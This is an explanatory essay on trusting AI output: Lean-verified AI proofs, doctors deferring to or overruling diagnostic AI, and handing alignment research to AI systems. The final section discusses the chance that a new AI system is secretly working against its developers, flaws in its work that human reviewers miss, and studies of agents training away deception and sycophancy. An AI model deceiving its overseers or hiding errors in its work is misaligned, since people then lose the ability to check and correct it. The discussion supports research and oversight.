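Computers have worked backwards from every checkmate to find how each position with seven or fewer pieces ends with perfect play, so players don't need an engine's evaluation of these positions. One of the forced wins takes 549 moves, most of which make no sense to a grandmaster. He doesn't have to rely on the evaluation of the program that suggested them, because the position has been completely solved.

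### What Lean checks

Mathematicians have a comparable check for a much wider range of problems. Lean is a proof assistant, a program in which people or AI systems write proofs as computer code. The writer states the theorem in Lean's language, with every term exactly defined, and then writes the proof, which may draw on a large library of theorems that Lean has already accepted. Software breaks the argument into tiny steps, and a small core program checks that each follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier results. If one step fails, Lean rejects the proof, even if a Fields medallist wrote it.

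In Lean, an author can get around this by writing "sorry" in place of a missing argument, or by assuming something as an extra axiom. Both are easy to find, and anyone relying on a Lean proof should check for them.

Lean doesn't check whether the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant. Suppose she wants to prove Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. By mistake, she writes a statement about every even number that is both greater than 2 and less than 2. There are no such numbers, so the statement is trivially true and Lean will accept a very short proof. The proof is valid, but it doesn't settle the conjecture. Real mismatches are subtler, and finding them takes someone who understands both the mathematics and Lean.

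A certificate also does not show that the proof in an accompanying paper is right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give a simple example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. The theorem is that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They wrote a false proof that factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 when x is 0, although the original expression equals 1. They then asked ChatGPT to turn this proof into Lean code. ChatGPT used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the code, which was a valid proof of the theorem but not a translation of the false one.

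Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences between the paper and the code for a much harder proof. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down, and published a paper and Lean code. At one point the paper bounds a function using four extra derivatives, while the nearest result in the code needs five. Bastounis and colleagues say the code doesn't show that the paper is right, but they don't claim that the paper is wrong. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

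Bastounis and colleagues also argue that translating mathematical prose faithfully is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. But that result covers every possible text, and a mathematician can still compare one short statement with its formal version. That comparison is what matters to someone who only wants to know whether a theorem is true.

Formal checking has also become much easier. In 2013 Harald Helfgott, a mathematician at France's National Center for Scientific Research, claimed to have proved that every odd number above 5 is the sum of three primes. His argument eventually ran to more than 500 pages. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a formal check of the proof was complete by 10 November 2026. The startup Axiom Math formalised another vast theorem and says it found 96 minor, correctable errors in 47 published papers while doing so. So a few slips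 in an AI's proofs don't by themselves show that it is worse at mathematics than people.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from the same unreleased model, covering 372 open problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) says OpenAI claimed to have fully solved 63% of the problems and solved special cases of another 27%.

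About 42% of the main results came with complete Lean proofs, though Quanta Magazine puts the figure at about a third. One of them concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros govern how the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis says that all its non-trivial zeros have real part 1/2. The model's proof shows that none has a real part above 7/8. Mathematicians had previously ruled out only a thin, narrowing region. The formal statement is nine lines long and uses the standard library's definition of the function, so a mismatch with the original problem would be hard to hide. But four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements in general matched the original problems.

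OpenAI was fairly open about the rest. It described the manuscripts as raw research data rather than polished papers, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). It also said that some unformalised results could contain issues, and promised to fix them quickly and keep the old versions public, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. In August, OpenAI had released ten results with Lean proofs and taken responsibility for their correctness in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*.

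OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after releasing them because a wrong sign invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). It also revised 14 others, with changes ranging from repaired proofs to an updated citation. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, OpenAI says its own audit found the problems, but Infobae credits outside experts with spotting the error behind the withdrawals. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs will have errors, possibly serious ones. He worries mainly about those without Lean proofs.

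Many of the papers are also hard to read. The mathematician Roland Bauerschmidt called some of them AI garbage and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Another mathematician, Melissa Lee, recounts in Superinteressante's *Matematicalipse* that she asked GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model already on the market, about one of the prominent results, and its output described the result as a serious hallucination. One AI's assessment of another's proof is only more testimony, and this one came from a model with a weaker record in mathematics than the one that produced the proof.

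By late November, mathematicians had not yet checked one of the most important results, a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. The number theorist Dong-ryul Kim told the *Financial Times* that the proof had simplified his work but that he didn't know whether anyone understood it, according to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026). The same report says that researchers have verified a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis that a mathematician at Anthropic obtained with the company's Claude model. If so, the zeta result follows immediately, because zeros that all have real part 1/2 can't have a real part above 7/8.

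A good record gives people a reason to defer to a source, but they don't need to defer if they can check the answer. A mathematician who has read the nine-line statement and run Lean on the proof doesn't have to trust the model or OpenAI about the zeta function. She would be equally justified in accepting the result if it came from an unreliable source. She does have to trust Lean's core program and the library's definitions, but many people have examined both without needing to know anything about this proof.

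Most people can't judge even the statement of a machine-checked proof, so they have to trust someone who can. In October OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, has a sound mathematical basis. It asked five outside physicists to assess the result. They confirmed that the roughly one million lines of Lean code addressed the right problem, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. They also said of the 1,147-page written proof that "we do not claim to fully understand" it. The public is therefore trusting the physicists about whether the code addresses the right problem, which is a much smaller matter than whether the whole proof is right.

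A certificate doesn't explain why a theorem is true, which mathematicians also want to know. They will still need someone who can read the proof and explain it, much as a chess player may need a coach to explain an engine's move.

### What the unchecked proofs inherit

More than half of the 372 results in OpenAI's October release had no Lean proof. The same model produced the other results, about 156 (42%), which shows that it can prove hard theorems. But these certified results don't show how often the model is right when it claims to have proved one, so they aren't enough reason to believe the rest. A chess engine's losses count against its rating, whereas the model's false proofs are rejected by Lean and never join the list of certified results.

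The certificates may even be a reason to worry more about the rest. Suppose that a fraction e of all the results are wrong, that a fraction c have certificates, and that every certified result is right. All the errors must then be among the others, whose error rate is

e / (1 − c)

If 5% of the results are wrong overall and 42% have certificates, 8.6% of the uncertified ones are wrong. Some results may lack a certificate only because they rely on mathematics that nobody has yet put into Lean. Others may lack one because somebody tried to formalise the proof and failed.

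Mathematicians regularly receive worthless proofs of famous conjectures from strangers, and they usually and reasonably ignore them. But if a model has produced many certified proofs, its uncertified ones deserve a careful reading, even when they are badly written. That record isn't enough reason to believe an uncertified proof, though, and a mathematician who builds her own theorem on one should say so.

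The problems OpenAI left out matter too. The model attempted about 4,000, and the company published the results it judged significant enough, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. If the model reported that it couldn't solve the others, then it often fails, but its claims aren't necessarily unreliable. If it produced a plausible false proof each time, the reliability of the published results depends on how well the company caught the false ones. Suppose it solved 350 of the 4,000 problems and wrote false proofs for the other 3,650. If 1% of the false proofs got past the company's checks, about 37 of the published results, or 9%, would be wrong. If it had attempted only 400 problems and solved the same 350, the same checks would have let through about one false proof every two releases.

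Sutherland is right to want OpenAI to publish the failures as well, because without them nobody can do this calculation with real numbers. The developer Simon Willison (2026) had raised the same problem about the August release. OpenAI said it had spent less than $2,000 on each of the ten solutions, but he pointed out that it hadn't said how many problems it had spent that on without solving them. The October release did at least include the number of attempts.

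Lean checks whether a proof is correct, not how it was found, so it can't confirm OpenAI's statement to Scientific American that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. Sutherland says in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that people should treat such claims as unverified until they can use the model and replicate the results. Lean also doesn't check whether a theorem is new. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, GPT-5 had only found existing solutions that the keeper of a list of such problems had missed.

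A better record would come from problems that somebody else chose in advance. Epoch AI, a research organisation, has begun testing models on a fixed list of unsolved Erdős problems, so the failures count too. Mathematicians could also pick some of OpenAI's uncertified results at random and try to formalise them. If they tried 30 and all 30 held up, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about one in ten of the uncertified results were wrong.

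That would still be too many for results that build on each other. One version of Hilbert's tenth problem asks whether any algorithm can tell which equations have solutions in fractions. The model's answer relies on two other new results from the same release. If each of the three papers has a 90% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that the whole argument holds is 0.9³, or about 73%. Lean proofs of the two supporting results would raise that chance to 90%, and mathematicians would then have to check only the third paper.

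## AI in diagnosis: when doctors overrule the machine

A radiologist sees nothing wrong on a mammogram, but a program has marked a small area and given it the highest risk score. Unlike a mathematician with a Lean proof, she can't check the answer on the spot. If she calls the woman back, a biopsy may settle the question within weeks. If she doesn't, the woman may find a lump two years later, or the radiologist may never learn whether the program was right. But she is an expert herself, so she has better grounds for overruling the program than most patients have for overruling a doctor. Psychologists were studying how good those grounds are long before anyone built such a program.

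### Clinicians against formulas

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared experts' judgement with a formula, which might just be a list of points to add up. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, report that the formula did at least as well in every one. (One study had seemed to favour the experts, but its statistics were faulty.)

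A 1941 study tested a 30-item scale for predicting how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. Averaged over its 343 patients, the scale was right about 81% of the time and the psychiatric staff about 45%. The staff also decided at a meeting how well each patient had done, which probably raised the psychiatrists' score. Many of the scale's items were themselves psychiatrists' impressions, so the staff seem to have noticed the right things but combined them badly.

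Grove later gathered 136 such studies, on subjects from medical diagnosis to bankruptcy. The formula was clearly more accurate in 64, the experts were clearly more accurate in 8, and the two were about equally accurate in the other 64. A difference between 60% and 50% accuracy was just enough to count as clear. In most of the studies, the experts had all the information the formula had, and more. Their experience made little difference. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, the full report of the analysis by Grove, Zald and colleagues, found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average.

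Meehl thought people should sometimes overrule a formula. If a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but you know he has just broken his leg, you should ignore the formula because it doesn't take the leg into account. The experts in Grove's studies often had extra information of this kind and were still rarely more accurate than the formulas, so either such exceptions are uncommon or experts think they see them too often.

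Some clinicians replied that they use both methods and so don't need to choose between them. Grove and Meehl thought they still had to choose when the methods disagreed. If the formula predicts that a patient will become violent and the psychiatrist predicts that he won't, somebody has to decide whether to let him go home.

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found in 2015 that seeing a formula work can make people trust it less, so inexperience with formulas may not be the only reason doctors ignore them. In five experiments, people bet on the forecasts of either a statistical model or a person, for example about how well business students would do. Those who had watched the model make forecasts were less likely to bet on it, even if they had seen it beat the person. They lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made the same mistake. This outside test weakened the model's authority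 even though the model had passed it, because people noticed the model's errors and didn't compare them with their own.

Meehl's finding that statistical prediction generally matches or beats clinical judgment has held up very well, according to *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), a review of his work. People's reluctance to rely on algorithms, known as "algorithm aversion", has turned out to be less general than it first appeared. Logg, Minson and Moore reported in 2019 that laypeople often gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Professional forecasters gave algorithmic advice less weight than laypeople did, and were less accurate as a result. Dietvorst and his colleagues found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. A doctor using a diagnostic program is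 a professional like those forecasters, and she can adjust its output as much as she likes.

### Doctors with an AI at hand

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which about 180 radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. The researchers varied whether the radiologists saw an AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The AI alone was more accurate than most of the radiologists, yet seeing its predictions didn't make them more accurate on average. Confident predictions improved their accuracy, but uncertain ones reduced it. The radiologists did benefit from seeing the clinical history, which the AI never received.

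The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight compared with their own readings. They also treated the two as independent, although both were based on the same image. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists could unlearn these habits, it would usually be best to give a case to either the AI or a radiologist, not both.

The researchers in this experiment used the pooled opinion of five chest specialists at a New York hospital, rather than biopsies, to decide who was right. A radiologist or the AI would therefore have lost marks for spotting something the specialists had missed.

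Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 American doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases. Half of them could use the language model GPT-4 in addition to the usual reference works. The cases came from real patients with known diagnoses, and markers who didn't know which group a doctor was in graded the reasoning as well as the answer. Access to GPT-4 made almost no difference to the doctors' scores, but GPT-4 scored far higher than they did when the researchers gave it the cases directly.

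Some doctors in this trial probably rejected good advice, but many may never have seen the answer that GPT-4 gave the researchers. The doctors had to write their own questions to GPT-4, while the researchers used a carefully prepared prompt.

Everett and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, removed this obstacle. In their trial of 70 clinicians, the doctor and the AI each gave an independent opinion on a written case. The AI then produced a summary of where the two agreed and disagreed, with comments on both. This time the doctors improved a good deal:

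| Trial | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues, AI's opinion first | 75% | 85% | 90% |
| Everett and colleagues, doctor's opinion first | 75% | 82% | 90% |

The remaining gap between the assisted doctors and the AI in the later trial could be due to chance. So doctors don't always waste an AI's advice, though they may if they have to seek it out. Neither trial shows that doctors are unnecessary, because someone had already examined the patients and written down the findings that mattered, the part of the job that the psychiatrists of 1941 did well.

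### Wrong acceptance and wrong overruling

Doctors trained to use AI may still follow its advice when it is wrong. Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested this in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to judge its output critically. All diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73%, and the others scored 85%. If the errors did not affect scores on the three cases with sound advice, they lowered scores on the other three by an average of about 23 points.

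A hospital would soon stop using an AI that is wrong half the time, and doctors who saw it fail that often might learn to distrust it. Still, the trial shows that training and a warning aren't enough to make doctors catch the errors. Experience isn't enough either. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists suggestions for rating mammograms and told them the suggestions came from an AI. The most experienced radiologists chose the right rating 82% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only about 45% when it was wrong.

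Researchers can measure how often doctors wrongly accept an AI's advice by planting errors in it. Measuring how often doctors wrongly overrule an AI is harder in a working clinic, because a doctor who dismisses a true warning usually sends the patient home without further tests. A Swedish breast-screening trial offers some evidence. Two radiologists and an AI read each woman's mammogram independently, and a panel of radiologists discussed every image that any of them had flagged. Dembrower and colleagues reported in 2025 that the panel recalled about 5% of the women whom only the AI had flagged and about 14% of those whom only one radiologist had flagged. Among the women recalled, 22% of those flagged only by the AI had cancer, compared with 3.4% of those flagged by only one radiologist.

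For every 1,000 women whom only the AI flagged, the panel recalled about 50 and found 11 cancers, compared with 140 recalls and about 5 cancers for every 1,000 whom only one radiologist flagged. The panel seems to have required much stronger evidence to act on the AI's warning than on a radiologist's. This doesn't prove that the panel was wrong to dismiss the AI's other warnings, since the AI may have flagged a few obvious cancers and many harmless shadows. To find out, someone would have to follow the women whom the panel didn't recall.

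The best evidence comes from another Swedish trial, MASAI, which did follow them. It randomised more than 100,000 women into two groups. In one, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is standard in Sweden. In the other, an AI scored the images for risk, and a single radiologist read most of them with the AI's marks available. Two radiologists read those with the highest scores. Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported 6.4 cancers found per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. Radiologists did 44% fewer readings with AI, and the share of women with a false alarm was slightly higher, at 1.5% compared with 1.4%.

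Results published in January 2026 covered the two years after screening, when doctors diagnosed 1.55 further cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other. The difference could be chance, but the results make it unlikely that the radiologists with AI were missing many more dangerous cancers. The trial used biopsies and two years of follow-up to establish who had cancer, so its standard did not depend on other radiologists' opinions of the same images. A biopsy can't show whether a small tumour would ever have harmed the woman, and some of the extra cancers may have been harmless.

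An individual radiologist also has little chance to learn from her mistakes. If she reads 5,000 mammograms a year and misses cancers at the same rate as the AI group, about eight of the cancers she misses each year will be diagnosed within two years, possibly at another hospital. On Kahneman and Klein's account of expert intuition, such rare and delayed feedback is a poor way to learn when to overrule a machine.

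Benefits to patients' health have been harder to show in trials outside radiology. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, tested a system built on an OpenAI model that checks a clinician's notes during the visit and warns of possible mistakes. The study, which OpenAI helped run, covered 39,849 visits in 2025. Independent doctors reviewed a sample of the records and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the system. Their patients were not significantly more likely to report getting better. Either the errors were mostly minor, or the reviewing doctors were partly measuring how good the notes looked.

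Most of these trials used AI models that companies have since replaced with stronger ones. Doctors do more harm when they wrongly overrule a better model. A better model also gives them fewer errors to learn from, so they may get worse at spotting the ones that remain.

### Can a program be an authority?

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, argues that some AI systems are artificial epistemic authorities. These systems are more reliable than their users in some field, and users often can't follow how they reach their answers, much as laypeople can't follow experts. Lange then asks whether a user should let such a system's output replace her own reasons, as Zagzebski and other defenders of preemption recommend with human experts. The track-record argument for preemption looks even stronger with AI, because a program doesn't get tired and may be more accurate than any person.

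Lange nevertheless thinks that preemption is riskier with AI. A doctor who knows a program's excellent record may assume that it has already taken into account whatever she noticed, even if it never received that information. A colleague who lacks the knowledge for a case may hesitate or contradict himself, but a program can present a wrong answer exactly as it presents a right one. If the program gives no reasons, a doctor who sets her own aside is left with none for the diagnosis. Lange also worries that people surrounded by information selected by AI may be unable to tell when it has misled them.

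He therefore prefers the total evidence view, which Lackey defends for human experts. In his version, a user should withhold deference in four situations:

- the question lies outside the field in which someone has validated the system
- there are signs of bias or repeated errors
- a comparably reliable person or system disagrees
- the user has evidence that the system plausibly didn't consider

Otherwise she should defer. Lange thinks few current systems qualify as authorities, though narrow medical imaging programs with rigorous clinical validation come close.

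Qazi's trial supports what Lange says about missing signs of failure. The doctors had medical knowledge and a warning that AI makes mistakes, but they still accepted many of the planted errors. Lange's suggestion that AI will always seem infallible is harder to reconcile with Dietvorst's experiments, in which people gave up on a model after seeing it err. This may be because Dietvorst's participants learned the right answer straight after each forecast, while a radiologist may never learn that the program was wrong about a particular woman.

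The total evidence view fits the radiology results less well. On this view, a doctor should combine the program's output with her own reasons, but Agarwal's radiologists got this step wrong. Grove and Meehl's studies support the same conclusion. A perfect reasoner would do no worse by weighing all the evidence, but a real one may do better with a cruder rule, such as recalling every woman whose score is above a certain level. Lange mentions a better option, in which the doctor tells the AI what she alone has noticed and asks again, so that the AI combines the evidence.

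Lange's list of exceptions is also closer to preemption than its name suggests. When none of the exceptions applies, the user defers, and Grundmann, who defends preemption, allows a patient much the same exceptions with her doctor. The two accounts differ mainly over whether the user's remaining doubts should lower her confidence.

The exceptions are hard to apply at a hospital workstation too. The radiologist can't tell whether her disagreement with the program counts as disagreement from a "comparably reliable" expert unless she knows her own error rate and the program's on images like this one, and few radiologists do. The last exception is easier to use. If she knows that the woman had surgery on that breast last year and the program doesn't have that information, she has the kind of fact that Meehl illustrated with a broken leg.

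Lange hopes that the total evidence view will keep doctors' skills alive by giving them a reason to go on thinking. Doctors who use AI probably do risk losing those skills. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked at colonoscopies that Polish doctors performed without AI, before and after their clinics introduced an AI that highlights growths. The share in which the doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28% to 22%. The study was not a randomised trial, so another change at the clinics may explain the drop. But nobody had told these doctors to let the AI's output replace their own judgement, and their skill seems to have slipped anyway. A rule about how to weigh evidence may do less to preserve that skill than regular practice with the AI switched off.

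The philosopher Rico Hauswald has a simpler account of why a program can be an authority. As Bell (2026) describes it in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, the usual definitions exclude AI because they require an authority to have beliefs or to intend to tell people something. Hauswald instead counts anything as an epistemic authority if it indicates the truth of a claim strongly enough that a person should believe the claim. Bell objects that this reduces authority to mere reliability, since tree rings would then be authorities on the age of trees.

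The objection to the definition is fair, but reliability may be all a radiologist needs. Doctors depend on blood tests without thinking of them as authorities. They can interpret a positive result sensibly because they know roughly how often the test is wrong. A mammography program with a published error rate can be used in the same way. Hauswald's account helps less with a chatbot, which can answer questions about any disease and has no single error rate. A doctor who has seen it do well on pneumonia knows little about how it will do on a rare tropical fever.

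Bell proposes treating an AI like a human informant unless a relevant difference between them prevents it. A doctor whose two programs disagree could then use Goldman's tests, such as track record and bias. The track record test is easy to apply to AI. Agreement between programs needs more careful interpretation, since two programs trained on the same images may make the same mistakes.

Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024) argue in *Experts or Authorities?* that an AI cannot be an expert, because expertise requires a relation to understanding, along with intellectual abilities that AI systems don't show. According to *New Publication*, a summary from the University of Zurich's biomedical ethics institute (IBME), they allow AI only "weak authority in certain contexts". They think a person who successfully makes an AI part of her own work forms a hybrid with it that can be both an expert and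 an authority.

Trials can show how well a hybrid of doctor and program performs, even if they can't settle whether the program understands cancer. In MASAI, the hybrid was better at finding cancer than two radiologists. In Goh's trial, it was barely better than a doctor alone and much worse than GPT-4 alone. Ferrario and colleagues could reply that Goh's doctors hadn't successfully made GPT-4 part of their work. That is plausible, but a hospital would then need a way to tell successful hybrids from failed ones, and the obvious way is a trial. If the trial shows that the program does better alone, it is hard to see why patients should prefer the hybrid's judgment just because the doctor in it understands medicine.

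Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, say that people who compare AI with experts needn't be claiming that it is one, only that it could be a source of authority and trust. They add that something can be both a scientific instrument and an expert. A doctor can accept the first point without deciding the second, because her reason for believing a mammography score is how often such scores have been right.

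### When the machine shows its reasoning

Many language models now generate a chain of thought, which is text they produce before answering. Users may see this text, or a summary of it, as a series of reasoning steps. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) argues that this display can give a model more authority than it deserves. The text improves the model's answers, but it doesn't always reflect how the model arrived at them. It looks to readers like the work of a mind, and a reader who also believes that machines are cleverer and more objective than people may defer to that apparent mind.

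This argument is conceptual, and Lack and colleagues ran no experiment to test it. They say that a displayed chain of thought doesn't necessarily increase deference. They argue that the display makes the machine look like something a person could defer to, but that it is the belief in the machine's superiority that persuades people to defer.

They do cite experiments by others, mostly on different kinds of explanation. In one, many participants failed to notice that the explanations shown with an AI's outputs contradicted each other. Some who saw an explanation that conflicted with known medical facts concluded that "the model must know something I don't". Other experiments found that explanations changed how much weight clinicians gave to an AI's advice without making them better at telling good advice from bad. In tests on diagnosing skin conditions, explanations led laypeople to follow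 the AI too readily, while experienced doctors were better at resisting wrong advice. This evidence makes the argument plausible, but confirming it would take a trial. One could give doctors identical diagnoses with and without the displayed reasoning, make some of them wrong, and count how many errors each group accepts.

Lack and colleagues would discourage people from asking models to explain their answers, and would limit displayed reasoning in high-stakes settings. They think well-designed clinical studies give people a better reason to rely on a program. They borrow an argument from the philosopher Alex John London, who points out that doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing exactly how they work, because trials have shown that patients get better. A good trial can justify using a diagnostic program in the same way.

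This is a good argument against treating displayed reasoning as proof that a program is reliable, but it doesn't show that doctors are better off without that reasoning. If the displayed steps mention a potassium level that isn't in the patient's chart, the doctor can catch the error whether or not the steps show how the model really worked. The AI in Everett's trial commented on its disagreements with the doctors, and they did well with it, though the trial had no group that saw the AI's diagnosis without the comments. Displayed reasons are probably most useful when they include claims about the patient that a doctor can check, and most dangerous when they merely sound thoughtful.

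### When doctor, machine and patient disagree

When the radiologist and the program disagree, the hospital still needs a decision. In ordinary practice the radiologist decides whether to recall the woman. The radiologist's job confers this power, even if the program is more accurate. In MASAI, the program's output determined how many radiologists would read an image, but radiologists still decided whom to recall.

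The patient has a different kind of authority: the right to decide what happens to her body, which doesn't depend on her knowing anything about breast cancer. She can refuse a biopsy even if the radiologist and the program both recommend one. She can't use a chatbot's recommendation to force a doctor to operate, but she can ask for another opinion or go to another hospital.

Legal responsibility also falls mostly on the doctor. Lack and colleagues note that courts judge clinicians, including their use of tools, by what a reasonable physician would do. Under the "learned intermediary" rule, the doctor is expected to understand a technology well enough to apply it with judgement. A patient may also be able to sue the hospital, or the manufacturer if the product was defective, but she can't sue the program. Koskinen (2023), in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*,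 describes a widely held view that trust, as opposed to mere reliance, is possible only between agents who can answer for what they do. She is writing about science, but the view fits medicine well. If it is right, a patient can rely on the program but can trust only the people who chose to use it.

The reasonable-physician standard becomes awkward once the program is better than the physician. Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked American adults to act as jurors in an imaginary lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. With no AI in the story, 56% sided with the patient. When an AI had also missed the bleed, 50% did. When the AI had caught it and the radiologist had overruled it, 73% did. In a version about lung cancer, the share rose similarly, from 65% to 79%. Telling the jurors how often the AI was wrong made them more lenient toward the radiologist.

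These jurors used the AI as an outside test of the doctor, which seems reasonable, since a correct warning is some evidence that a careful person could have seen the bleed. But they heard only about a patient who was harmed when a doctor overruled the AI. A woman has no reason to sue when a radiologist dismisses a false alarm and spares her a needless biopsy. Radiologists who fear lawsuits may therefore accept warnings they would otherwise have rightly dismissed, much as New York's heart surgeons avoided patients who might worsen their figures. A hospital could limit this by recording how often its radiologists are right to overrule the AI, as long as it also follows up on the patients they send home.

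More and more patients arrive with an AI's opinion. In a trial of 1,298 British adults published in 2026, Bean and colleagues gave people short descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong. Doctors had written the descriptions and agreed on the answers. When given the descriptions directly, language models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. People who consulted the same models named one in less than 35% of cases, no better than people who used a search engine or any other method they chose. Some left out important symptoms, and others didn't pick the right suggestion from the model's list.

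When a patient says that a chatbot disagrees with her doctor, the chatbot may therefore have been given only half of her symptoms. The doctor could ask to see the conversation, add the missing details from her medical notes and run it again. If the chatbot still gives a different diagnosis, he has a reason to order another test. If it now agrees with him, the patient has learned little about which of them to believe the next time they disagree, because he supplied half of the information.

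## Giving AI safety research to AI systems: when the test itself is disputed

A hospital can check its mammography program by following patients for two years and counting the cancers the program missed. Developers of a powerful new AI system can't always test it this way, because some of the harms they want to rule out would be irreversible. They need to know beforehand whether the system is aligned, meaning that it reliably does what people intend, even when nobody is watching. Some of the AI safety researchers working on this problem expect to hand most of the work to AI systems.

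### What deferring would mean

*How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, an essay from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, describes a very complete version of the plan. AI systems would do virtually all the work of building more capable and better aligned successors, handle outside dangers such as rival AI projects, and make the strategic decisions. People would keep the power to correct the systems or shut them down, and would decide long-run questions such as how to govern the Earth. Patients usually bring their own questions to a doctor, but under this plan the AI systems would mostly decide which questions to work on.

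The essay argues that speed may make this hard to avoid. AI systems about as capable as the best human experts might work more than 30 times faster than people, so a developer who waited for human decisions would fall behind one who didn't. The essay calls deferring in a rush hugely risky and says more time would be much better, but argues that if developers can't get more time, deferring is probably their best option. This competition explains why people might stop checking AI systems, but it doesn't give them a good reason to believe the systems' output.

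The first systems wouldn't have to be perfect. If they were good enough, they would make their successors better aligned and wiser, and those would improve the next generation. The essay expresses fair confidence that something like this could happen, but uncertainty about how good the first systems would have to be. Nguyen's runaway echo chamber is the same process in reverse, since a system with poor judgement would use that judgement to shape its successor.

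People can easily check some safety research, for example by running a program to see whether it works or using software such as Lean to check a proof. It is much harder to judge whether an experiment on a small model reveals anything about a much larger one. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) call such work "fuzzy" because it has no clear criteria for success, and worry most about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong. Developers train AI systems partly on human approval, so the mistakes that survive training will tend to be ones that people don't notice.

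Combining the results is also hard. Suppose developers start with even odds that a new system is secretly working against them, and each of ten reassuring papers halves those odds. If the papers are independent, the probability falls to about 0.1%. But if there is a 10% chance that all ten rest on the same mistaken assumption and provide no evidence, the probability is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50%, or about 5%. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI researchers to share more assumptions than human ones do, because copies of one model have the same training. Physicists believed for decades in an ether that carried light, until later experiments corrected them. Developers who wrongly conclude that a dangerous AI system is safe might not get the chance to correct their mistake.

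### Ten faults that researchers could score

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents a part of safety research that is comparatively easy to score. They chose ten known faults of language models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each fault, five agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, used it to train a small model for about half an hour, received a score and tried again.

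The score was the share of the gap to a perfect result that the method closed:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that answers honestly 60% of the time before training and 80% afterwards has closed half the gap to 100%. The agents had to improve three to five benchmarks at once, and their overall score was the geometric mean of the shares of each gap they closed. An agent that closed 60%, 60% and 0% of the gaps on three benchmarks would score zero, while one that closed 30% of each would score 30%. The researchers also rejected methods that made a model clearly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

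For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods the researchers selected for further tests also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and mostly still worked in longer conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. When agents worked towards only one benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise.

The researchers also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with an average of two and a half years' experience in AI safety. These ideas covered seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest wasn't equal. The people had up to eight hours to develop an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing its score, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored attempts. The highest of many noisy scores tends to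 overstate how good the winning method is. If all 150 methods were equally good and each score had a random error of 3 points, the winner would look about 8 points better than it was.

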